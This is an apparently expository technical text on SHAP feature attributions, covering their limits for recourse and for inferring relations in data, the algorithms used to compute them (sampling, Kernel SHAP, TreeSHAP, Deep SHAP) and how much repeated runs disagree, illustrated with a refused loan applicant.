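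A worst-case theorem does not show that SHAP fails for typical models, so a further proposition covers the average case. It concerns models of the form $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a background average of $x^n$ between ½ and 1. According to the proposition, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models. This is true if the background average of $x$ is zero, but the proposition does not state that condition. If every background value is 0.8 and $n=2$, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

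Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For twenty test inputs per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP values performed close to random guessing in nearly all the tests of recourse and of sensitivity to a feature. Simpler local methods, such as the model's slope and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input), did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, every method performed close to random guessing.

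Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change. These runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output changes by over 1%, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. An applicant with a definite plan, such as paying off a particular debt, needs only one run.

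### Relations in the data

Researchers also use SHAP to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

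To test whether such conclusions are justified, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, one for every combination of three levels of four factors: the number of features, the correlation between features, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interaction terms. They wrote the formulas that generated the outcomes, so they knew the true relations. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, kept the best and compared its explanations with the true relations.

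Direction alignment is how often a feature's SHAP value moves the same way as the true outcome when the feature changes. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' mean absolute SHAP values calculated from the trained model and those calculated from the true formula. SHAP did well on both measures on average, but its strength alignment fell to about 0.5 for the worst datasets.

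Correlation between features harmed the explanations most, even when the models were highly accurate. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. In one dataset with twenty features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but they cannot both be the true ranking. Averaging the explanations over the ten models improved direction alignment but did not remove the bad cases.

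Disagreement between models is at least a useful warning, because an analyst can measure it without knowing the truth. Agreement between the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.792 with strength alignment, compared with only 0.088 for agreement between their predictions. Neither kind of agreement was very informative about direction alignment, with correlations of 0.326 and 0.344.

The good average results for direction are compatible with the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues because the two tests use SHAP values differently. Wang and colleagues compare a feature's SHAP values before and after a change. In the debt example, moving from 40% to 41% raises the SHAP value from 1 to 1.1 in one model and lowers it to 0.9 in the other, so the comparison gives the correct direction for both. The average background score cancels out of the comparison. The impossibility theorem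 applies to someone who has only the SHAP values for the original input.

The strength test is more lenient than it looks because both rankings use mean absolute SHAP values. It therefore measures how well the model learned the true formula, not whether those values are a good measure of importance. The simulations were also easier than real data because they included every feature that influenced the outcome, apart from random noise. Loan records may omit the real cause of a default, such as an illness, and include only its effects.

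### Three questions about one refusal

Much of the trouble comes from using one set of numbers to answer different questions. For the refused applicant, the answers are quite different.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score divide among the features? | SHAP values with a stated value function | Against the four past applicants, 1.75 for the missed payment and 0.75 for debt |
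| What would change the decision? | Run the model on changed inputs | Low debt or no missed payment would each reduce the score to 1, and the lender would approve the loan |
| What causes people to default? | Experiments, or causal analysis of loan records | The model alone cannot answer this |

The missed payment ranks first by SHAP value, but the applicant cannot undo it. Paying down the debt would be enough to get the loan. If the applicant paid it down by borrowing from a relative without the lender knowing, the score would fall but the risk of default might not.

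The SHAP values account for the difference between this applicant's score of 3 and the average score of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a comparison may not match anyone's expectations, because there may be no case with the average output. Here, no applicant can score 0.5, because the model only gives scores of 0, 1 and 3.

### Where a division is useful

A division can still help a developer who knows the value function find faults in a model. Suppose the lender's developer calculates exact marginal SHAP values and finds a large one for the application's serial number. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero, so the model must be using the serial number for at least some inputs. The developer can identify this fault without treating the SHAP value as advice or as evidence about defaults. However, a SHAP value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature,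 because the feature's effects can cancel.

SHAP values also summarise some models very well. In a model that adds up separate functions of single features, plotting a feature's marginal SHAP values against its values reproduces the shape of that feature's function exactly. When features interact, the points spread out vertically, and the plot is only a rough summary.

Kumar and colleagues accept the use of SHAP in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation, but they doubt that users generally know what that interpretation is. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Weerts and colleagues, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

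SHAP is also not a safe way to audit a developer who has something to hide. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic mixtures of feature values that marginal SHAP calculations use, so the explanations made the models look fair.

For research about the world, Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. As an example, they cite a study of restaurant survival in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might matter, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions.

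## How SHAP values are computed

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, and under the marginal value function the model must score every background row for each coalition. With 30 features and 100 background rows, one explanation takes more than 100 billion predictions, or about 30 hours at a million predictions a second.

No known fast method computes exact SHAP values for every model. Exact values are #P-hard to compute in general, even for the probability from a logistic regression with independent features (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026, *QuadraSHAP*). A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. But the log-odds from the same regression are a simple sum, so their marginal SHAP values take only one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. Whether an exact calculation is feasible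 can therefore depend on whether the output being explained is the probability or the log-odds.

### Permutation sampling

Sampling some of the coalitions works for any model. The simplest method follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders. It draws a random order of the features, starts with all of them absent, and adds them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the value function. It repeats this for many orders and averages each feature's contributions.

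Adding $M$ features one at a time in a given order produces $M+1$ coalitions. The empty and full coalitions are the same for every order, so each order adds only $M-1$ coalitions to evaluate. With 30 features, 100 background rows and 500 orders, this takes about 1.45 million predictions, compared with about 100 billion for evaluating every coalition.

In the example of the refused applicant and the four past applicants, debt adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while the missed payment adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. If seven of ten random orders put debt first, the program reports 0.65 for debt and 1.85 for the missed payment, although the exact values are 0.75 and 1.75. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it requires four times as many. For debt, the standard error is about 0.08 with ten orders and 0.008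 with a thousand.

The two estimates still add up to exactly 2.5, because the contributions in each order do. The estimates might not add up exactly if the program drew separate samples for each feature, as in the older method that Lundberg and Lee call Shapley sampling values.

Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Each feature in a pair then comes before the other once, so the two split the effect of their interaction equally, as the Shapley value requires. If the value function has no interactions among more than two features, a single order and its reverse give exact SHAP values for any number of features. With an interaction among three features, the middle one gets no credit for it in either order, so the program has to average over more orders.

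### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own general method, Kernel SHAP, turns the calculation into a regression. A SHAP explanation can be read as a prediction of what each coalition is worth, namely the base value plus the shares of the features that are present. If the features interact, no set of shares predicts every coalition correctly. Kernel SHAP chooses the shares with the smallest weighted squared error:

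$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\pi(S)\Big[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

LIME fits the same kind of regression but uses heuristic weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that with the weights $\pi(S)$ the solution is the Shapley value. They acknowledge that economists published an equivalent formulation in 1988.

For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator of $\pi(S)$ is zero and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the regression must fit those two coalitions perfectly, so the software imposes two constraints instead:

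$$\phi_0=v(\varnothing),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The second constraint is local accuracy. In practice, the program uses it to write one share in terms of the others, then solves an ordinary weighted regression for the remaining $M-1$ shares.

The glove game is small enough to do by hand. Let the right-hand owner's share be $r$ and the left-hand owners' shares be $a$ and $b$, with $r+a+b=1$. With three players, the six coalitions between the two ends all have the same weight, one-third. Each owner alone is worth nothing, so the squared errors are $r^2$, $a^2$ and $b^2$. The right-hand owner together with the first left-hand owner is worth 1, while the explanation predicts $r+a=1-b$, so the error is $b$. The same argument gives $a$ for the other matching pair. The two left-hand owners are worth nothing together, and the explanation predicts $a+b=1-r$. The regression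 therefore minimises

$$\underbrace{r^2+a^2+b^2}_{\text{one owner}}+\underbrace{a^2+b^2+(1-r)^2}_{\text{two owners}}.$$

The minimum is at $r=\tfrac23$ and $a=b=\tfrac16$, which are the Shapley values.

Realistic models have too many coalitions for this, so Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample. If the sample for the glove game contains only the three single owners, the regression minimises $r^2+a^2+b^2$ and gives each owner one-third of a dollar. If it contains only the three pairs, the regression gives the whole dollar to the right-hand owner. Both answers are badly wrong, yet both add up to one dollar because the constraint forces them to. Checking that Kernel SHAP's values add up to the prediction therefore doesn't show whether the sample was large enough.

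The way the program samples coalitions also affects accuracy. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the program draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, 39% of the draws contain either one feature or nine. *Leverage SHAP*, the method in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), first picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. This reduces the share of draws with one or nine features to 22% and produces more coalitions of intermediate size. The change halved the error on average, with particularly large gains when there were many features and few samples. The method also guarantees a limit on the regression's total error using a number of evaluations nearly proportional to the number of features, but this does not guarantee that each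 individual share is accurate in relative terms.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with separate sampling for each feature on two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used only three of a hundred. Kernel SHAP needed fewer predictions for the same accuracy, because every coalition it evaluates helps estimate every feature's SHAP value. More recent methods try to get more out of each evaluation by fitting a richer regression. For example, PolySHAP, a 2026 method that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, adds interaction terms.

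Both sampling methods can use any value function, but the usual software fills in absent features with values from background rows. With more samples, the results approach the marginal SHAP values defined by those background rows.

### The two versions of TreeSHAP

Lenders often use ensembles of decision trees, and for these there are algorithms that need no sampling of coalitions. By additivity, a program can explain each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, every input ends at a leaf, which holds an output and can be reached only by meeting certain conditions, such as "debt above 40% of income" and "no missed payment". A coalition's worth is a weighted sum over the leaves:

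$$v(S)=\sum_j c_j\,a_j(S)\,w_j(S).$$

Here $c_j$ is the output at leaf $j$. The term $a_j(S)$ is 1 if the explained input meets the leaf's conditions on the present features, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j(S)$ represents how often the absent features would meet the remaining conditions. The two versions of TreeSHAP compute this weight differently.

| | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
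| Data needed besides the trees | None, only the number of training rows that reached each node | Background rows |
| Weight $w_j(S)$ | At each split on an absent feature, the share of the training rows there that went towards the leaf, multiplied along the path | The share of background rows that meet all the leaf's conditions on absent features |
| Steps per explained input | Trees × leaves × depth² | Trees × leaves × background rows |

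For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, the path-dependent version takes about 2.3 million steps. The interventional version takes 6.4 million with 100 background rows and 64 million with 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show why background rows come to account for most of the computation.

Lundberg and colleagues published the path-dependent version first, in the paper with the fever and cough trees, and added the interventional one later. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for tree ensembles, have the path-dependent version built in. The shap package for Python offers both.

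The interventional version takes one background row at a time and goes through the leaves. At each leaf it looks for features on which only the explained input meets the conditions, and features on which only the background row does. If there are $a$ of the first and $b$ of the second, a mixed input reaches the leaf only when all $a$ features are present and all $b$ are absent. Counting the orders in which this happens gives the credit from that leaf:

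$$+\,c_j\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each of the } a \text{ features},\qquad -\,c_j\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each of the } b.$$

Features on which both rows meet the conditions get nothing from that leaf, and if neither row meets them on some feature, nobody does.

When the refused applicant is compared with the clean reference file, the leaf for high debt and a missed payment has an output of 3 and adds 1.5 to each feature. The leaf for high debt alone has an output of 1, and adds 0.5 to debt and −0.5 to the missed payment. The leaf for a missed payment alone adds −0.5 to debt and 0.5 to the missed payment, so each feature's total is 1.5, as before. Repeating this comparison for every background row and averaging the totals gives the marginal SHAP values.

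The path-dependent version also avoids listing coalitions. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's term, and the Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition. The algorithm therefore keeps one running total for each size, so its computation time grows with the square of the tree's depth rather than exponentially.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to reduce the computation for marginal SHAP values. A tree that never splits on a feature contributes nothing to that feature's SHAP value, so the calculation for each tree can skip the features it does not use. In an explainable boosting machine, an ensemble in which every tree uses at most two features, this leaves at most four coalitions per tree, however many features the whole model has. The shortcut does not work for the conditional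 value function, which can assign credit to features that a tree does not use.

### Faster tree algorithms

The interventional version repeats much of its work because it compares every explained input with every background row. A 2023 algorithm by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci avoids this by processing the background data once in advance. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes FastPD, which does the same. For each leaf and each set of features on the path to it, FastPD counts the background rows that would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on those features. The weights $w_j(S)$ require only these counts, so FastPD explains an input by looking up counts and adding. It also keeps the worth of every coalition, so it can report interactions separately instead of including them in the SHAP values.

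Liu and colleagues timed the methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees, a depth of 5 and seven features. They used the same rows both as background data and as inputs to explain.

| Method | 1,000 rows | 8,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every coalition directly | 217 s | 13,722 s |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 4.86 s | 295 s |
| Zern and colleagues' algorithm, and FastPD | 0.16–0.18 s | 1.26 s |
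| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.016 s | 0.09 s |

With eight times as many rows, the first two methods took about 60 times as long, while the newer ones took only seven or eight times as long. The implementations use different programming languages, so small differences in the table mean little. The number of counts FastPD stores can double with every additional feature on a path, so it suits shallow trees.

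For path-dependent values, the main effort has gone into reducing the cost of deep trees. Woodelf, which Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) introduced in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, handles baseline, path-dependent and marginal values in one framework. For path-dependent values its cost grows in proportion to the depth instead of its square, but it needs preparation that grows exponentially with the depth. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, take a different route, based on another way to write the Shapley value. Suppose every feature except $i$ is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and call the resulting random coalition $S_p$. Then

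$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[v(S_p\cup\{i\})-v(S_p)\big]\,dp.$$

For the refused applicant and the clean file, debt adds 1 if the missed payment is absent and 2 if it is present. If the missed payment is present with probability $p$, the expected contribution of debt is $(1-p)+2p=1+p$, which averages 1.5 over $p$ from 0 to 1.

In a tree, the expression under the integral is a polynomial in $p$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the exact integral of a polynomial from its values at a few well-chosen points. If no path uses more than $d$ different features, $d/2$ points, rounded up, are enough. With two features, one point is enough, $p=\tfrac12$, where debt's expected contribution is indeed 1.5. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points were enough in practice even for much deeper trees, because the remaining error was smaller than the rounding error in the software's output.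 The TreeGrad-Shap algorithm had already used this technique for SHAP values. Wettenstein and colleagues extended it to interactions and made it run efficiently on ordinary and graphics processors.

On twelve XGBoost models, the new algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. In the best case, explaining predictions for 1,000 images of clothing took 0.78 seconds instead of 8.3. XGBoost's developers merged the CPU code into the library for the release after version 3.2.0. The shap package calls XGBoost for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so the same line of a lender's code will run a different algorithm after an upgrade to that release.

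The two algorithms should agree apart from rounding error, which is not always negligible. Wettenstein and colleagues trained increasingly deep trees on the clothing images and checked whether the SHAP values still added up to the prediction. Beyond a depth of 32, TreeSHAP became unstable because it subtracts large intermediate numbers from each other and loses precision, while the new algorithm stayed accurate. Checking the sum is therefore a useful test of TreeSHAP, which, unlike Kernel SHAP, does not force the values to add up to the prediction.

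### Two trees for the same function

The path-dependent version is fast, but its value function depends on the order of the splits. Filom and colleagues show this with two small trees that give the same output for every input. The inputs are points in a square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis.

| Quarter of the square | Share of training rows | Output |
|---|---|---|
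| Lower left | 33% | 2.03 |
| Lower right | 1% | 2.03 |
| Upper left | 27% | 1 |
| Upper right | 39% | 2 |

The first tree splits on $x_2$, then splits only the upper half on $x_1$. The second tree splits on $x_1$, then splits both sides on $x_2$. The average output is 1.7402. For an input in the upper left quarter, which the paper calls region $R_2$, the output is 1, so the SHAP values of the two features must sum to −0.7402.

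Suppose only $x_1$ is known. The first tree splits first on the unknown $x_2$, so the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their training rows, which gives $0.34\times2.03+0.66\times1=1.350$. The second tree splits first on $x_1$, so the algorithm goes left and considers only the 60% of rows on that side, which gives $(0.33\times2.03+0.27\times1)/0.60=1.567$. If only $x_2$ is known, the first tree gives $(0.27\times1+0.39\times2)/0.66=1.591$ and the second gives $0.60\times1+0.40\times2=1.400$. The last row of the next table assumes that each value's position within its half makes no difference.

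| Calculation | $x_1$ known | $x_2$ known | SHAP value, $x_1$ | SHAP value, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

On each tree, the algorithm mixes the two standard value functions. When the only known feature is at the top of the tree, it averages over the matching rows, which is the conditional calculation. When the only known feature is lower down, it averages without regard to that feature, which is the marginal calculation. In an email reported by Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg said the implicit assumption is that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", but this does not fully describe the calculation. The second tree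 records the correct share of rows for all four quarters, and the conditional average for a known $x_2$ under those shares is 1.591, but the algorithm returns 1.400.

Filom and colleagues rank features by signed value, which makes $x_2$ the top feature in region $R_2$ for the first tree and $x_1$ for the second. Most users rank by absolute value, which makes $x_1$ the top feature for the first tree and $x_2$ for the second. With either method, the two trees rank the features in opposite orders in $R_2$, which contains 27% of cases.

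The first splits of the two trees also leave almost the same variance. Calculated from the same figures, it is 0.1595 for the first tree and 0.1576 for the second, so a slightly different sample of training rows could change which tree the training software builds. The explanations would then change even though the predictions did not.

The SHAP values for these trees violate implementation invariance, and consistency does not prevent this. From the first tree to the second, the contribution of $x_1$ rises from −0.390 to −0.174 when it is added first, and from −0.591 to −0.400 when it is added second. Consistency therefore requires its SHAP value to be no lower for the second tree, and it rises from −0.490 to −0.287. The theorem is correct about the two value functions, but the rise does not mean that the model now treats $x_1$ differently.

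In an example from Liu and colleagues, path-dependent TreeSHAP and marginal SHAP give one feature values with opposite signs. Two features can each be low or high, and the model returns 10 if they match and −5 if they do not. Of 2,500 training rows, 500 have both features low, 1,500 have both high, and 250 have each of the two mismatches, so the average output is 7. For an input with both features low, the model returns 10. If the tree splits on the first feature at the top, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives that feature 4.25 and the other −1.25. If the tree splits on the second feature at the top, the values are swapped. With either tree, the marginal SHAP value is 1.5 for each feature, as expected, because the model treats the features alike.

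More data would not solve the problem. The shares of training rows in the example equal the true probabilities, so with unlimited data the first tree's value for the first feature would still approach 4.25, not 1.5. Liu and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of just 0.3 and found that the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP, measured against the marginal SHAP value, did not fall as the sample grew. If the features are independent, the two versions approach the same values as the sample grows.

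To see how much this matters for real data, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets. They split each model into main effects and interactions, the parts that make up SHAP values, and measured the average size of the most important ones. In 33 datasets, path-dependent weights changed at least one of these sizes by more than 30% compared with marginal weights based on all the data. Marginal weights based on only 50 background rows produced differences that large in 18 datasets, and those based on 100 rows did so in nine. Path-dependent weights therefore approximated the full marginal calculation less well than a fairly small background sample did.

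### What "exact" means

Apart from rounding, each version of TreeSHAP returns the Shapley value of its own value function, with no error from sampling coalitions. Papers and software manuals describe both versions as exact, which is true in this sense. But a user may reasonably take "exact SHAP value" to mean the conditional or marginal value for the population the model is used on, and neither version guarantees that.

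The interventional version is exact for the background rows it receives. If these are a random sample, the result estimates the population's marginal SHAP value, with variance inversely proportional to the number of rows. According to Liu and colleagues, the shap package uses at most 100 rows, while the documentation that Filom and colleagues cite recommends between 100 and 1,000. Users can test whether a sample is large enough by doubling the number of rows and checking whether the answer changes noticeably. Filom and colleagues also derive a formula for CatBoost, a package whose trees use the same split across each level. The formula takes its weights from the whole training set, so it does not need a small background sample.

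Mohammadi and colleagues extend the integral formula to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature. These models include tree ensembles and Cox models, which doctors use to predict survival times. The user chooses a tolerance, and the program calculates in advance how many quadrature points will keep the error of every SHAP value below it. The guarantee explicitly excludes rounding error and the error from using a finite set of background rows.

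They tested it on a Cox model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from 396,065 DNA measurements. The full calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, the calculation needed at most 53 points and took 0.36 seconds, and no SHAP value differed from the full result by more than 0.0000002. But the background data included only 30 patients. With a random sample of that size, the standard error of a coalition's worth is about 18% of the standard deviation of the outputs being averaged. If the aim is to compare a patient with the whole population, using more background patients would improve the explanation far more than a smaller tolerance would.

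For path-dependent TreeSHAP, a larger sample would not close the gap. Lundberg and colleagues meant the method to estimate conditional values, but it computes something else whenever the features are dependent. A lender that uses it should say so, and should not describe the results as marginal or conditional SHAP values. The interventional version is the better choice for the refused applicant, because the order of the splits is an accident of training and does not explain why the model gave a particular score.

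### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed a fast approximation for neural networks called Deep SHAP. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which applies simple operations to the previous layer's results. Deep SHAP calculates the Shapley values for each simple operation, which is easy, and combines them by working backwards from the output.

To do this, it divides each share by the difference between the input's value and its reference value, which gives a multiplier. It then multiplies the multipliers along the path from the output to a feature, as the chain rule multiplies slopes. The result is exact if every operation is linear. Otherwise it is an approximation, because a multiplier that is right for one particular change in a layer may be wrong when only some of the features change.

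Sundararajan and Najmi use the product $x_1x_2x_3$ to show that computing Shapley values one network step at a time can give the wrong result. All three features equal 1, and their reference values are 0. The product is 1 only if all three are present, so each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. Suppose the network first computes $y=x_1x_2$ and then $yx_3$. At the last step, $y$ and $x_3$ contribute equally and get ½ each. At the earlier step, $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute equally to $y$, so they split its ½. The result is ¼, ¼ and ½ instead of ⅓ each.

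This happens because the layered calculation never adds $x_3$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Of the six orders in which the features can enter, it in effect uses only the four that keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. The last feature to enter gets all the credit. In those four orders, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each come last once and $x_3$ comes last twice, which gives the same ¼, ¼ and ½.

If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, Deep SHAP assigns the inputs ½, ¼ and ¼, although the function is the same. Deep SHAP therefore lacks implementation invariance, and in this example it also violates symmetry. It does satisfy local accuracy, since each step passes on everything it receives, so checking the sum of the attributions will not reveal the problem. Users can check Deep SHAP on a particular network by comparing it with permutation sampling on a few inputs, using the same reference values for both.

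## Whether repeated computations agree

An auditor who reruns the lender's explanation program on the same application may get different numbers. A program that samples coalitions will draw different ones each time. If it also draws its background rows at random, it will compare the applicant with different people. And if the lender retrains the model with another random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws), the model may change even though the training data have not.

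Sampling coalitions produces estimates that vary randomly around a fixed exact value. For example, with the four past applicants as the comparison, ten random orders gave debt a value of 0.65 instead of the exact 0.75, and another ten might give 0.8.

Changing the background rows changes the exact SHAP values, because each set of rows defines its own value function. Suppose the lender's full records have the same proportions as the eight past applicants, so debt gets 0.75 and the missed payment gets 1.25. Now suppose a program draws four rows, three with neither problem and one with high debt only. The exact values for those rows are 1.125 for debt and 1.625 for the missed payment. The base value has fallen from 1 to 0.25, so the shares have to add up to 2.75 instead of 2, however many coalitions the program uses.

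The values for the four rows are also an estimate, because random samples of rows give the right answer for the full records on average. If $\hat\phi$ is the program's output, $B$ the rows it drew and $D$ the full records, the error of one run is

$$\hat\phi-\phi(D)=\big[\hat\phi-\phi(B)\big]+\big[\phi(B)-\phi(D)\big].$$

Sampling more coalitions reduces only the error in the first bracket, and using more background rows reduces only the error in the second. For debt, the standard error from the background is $0.75/\sqrt{K}$ with $K$ rows, which is 0.075 with 100 rows.

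### An early measurement

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network on 70% of the records to predict death in hospital, and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed all the explanations with each one. They used Deep SHAP, which samples no coalitions, so only the background rows differed between runs.

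With ten times as many independent rows, the variance of an average should fall by a factor of 10. The variance of the SHAP values' sizes fell by a factor of 5 for heart rate and 23 for sodium, with the other variables in between.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP values over all patients and used two scores to compare the rankings from every pair of runs. The exact-order score, adapted from machine translation, splits each ranking into quarters and counts the pairs of neighbouring variables that both rankings share. The overlap score measures only how much the two rankings agree on which variables fall into each quarter. The exact-order score rose from 0.432 with 100 rows to 0.644 with 1,000, while the overlap score rose from 0.868 to 0.924.

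The exact-order score is so strict that if a quarter contains three variables and the last two swap places, it scores zero, because the rankings no longer share any neighbouring pair in the same order. The high overlap scores therefore suggest that most of the disagreement was between variables of similar importance. Both scores were lowest in the middle of the ranking. With 1,000 rows, the exact-order score was 0.657 for the most important quarter, 0.476 and 0.624 for the next two, and 0.818 for the least important.

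The study covers one dataset and one network, and its rankings are global. They don't show how much a single explanation varies, which a doctor looking at one patient or a lender explaining one refusal needs to know.

### Five runs for one applicant

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on four public datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. The two small datasets are Diabetes (392 rows, 8 features) and German Credit (988 rows, 16 features). The two large ones are Give Me Some Credit (45,000 rows, 10 features) and ACS Income (45,960 rows, 8 features). They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables.

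Their protocol uses two seeds. The model seed controls training and model selection, and the explainer seed controls the choice of 100 background rows. They held one seed fixed, varied the other over five runs, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each input. Most results come from Kernel SHAP with up to 1,024 coalitions.

They compared explanations in three ways. The first was the ordinary distance between the two lists of SHAP values. The second was the Jaccard distance between the two sets of top-three features, which is 0 if the sets match and 0.5, 0.8 or 1 if one, two or three features differ. The third was rank-biased overlap, which compares the whole rankings but gives more weight to the top ranks.

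The researchers simulated random explanations to judge whether a distance is large. For SHAP values, the simulation used a Dirichlet distribution to divide a total of 0.4 among the features at random. For rankings, it used a Mallows model to shuffle a common ranking, with small changes more likely than large ones. The researchers then counted how often real runs differed by more than the reference distances from these simulations.

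For the top three features, the reference distance was below 0.5, so any change in the set counted. The percentages therefore show how often two runs produced different top-three sets, and they do not depend on the Mallows model. For FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows, the top three differed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was for Give Me Some Credit, where even the top feature often changed.

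| Dataset | Two runs name different leading features | Five runs do not all name the same leading feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

By contrast, the distance between SHAP values exceeded its reference in at most 0.2% of comparisons for the two neural networks when there were 100 or more background rows. But that reference is high enough to miss small changes that reorder the features. It is about 0.15 for eight features and typical settings, whereas swapping two features with SHAP values of 0.05 and 0.04 produces a distance of only 0.014. Such a swap hardly matters to a developer who reads the numbers, but it could change the stated reason for a refusal if the lender gives only the top one.

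Conditional SHAP values also varied between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, two runs had the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons with a conditional estimator and 77.0% with a marginal one, averaged over two neural networks. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three matched in about 20% of comparisons.

Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation between explainer runs to the background rows, because the seed meant to control Kernel SHAP's coalitions had no effect when the program sampled them. Among the four main datasets, this mainly affects German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions. Eight features form only 256 and ten form 1,024, so the program could evaluate them all. When every run used the full training data as its background, the disagreement on Diabetes practically vanished, but on German Credit the top three features still differed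 in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks. Those runs shared the same model and background rows, so the sampled coalitions are the likely cause.

### Confident predictions

A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. For one applicant in German Credit, FT-Transformer gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but no two of the five runs produced the same top three features.

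| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

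In one extreme case, one run gave the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the main reasons, and another gave savings, the checking account and credit history. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues also compared confident predictions, those above 90% or below 10%, with predictions between 40% and 60%. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings for the confident predictions were no more stable, and sometimes less stable, for several types of model, possibly because many features have similar SHAP values in confident predictions, so small errors can reorder them.

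### Retraining on the same data

Hwang and colleagues also changed the model seed instead of the explainer seed. Retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, with exceptions for some models, but it changed them less on the two large ones. A small training set plausibly lets retraining produce more varied models, but the four datasets differ in many ways besides size.

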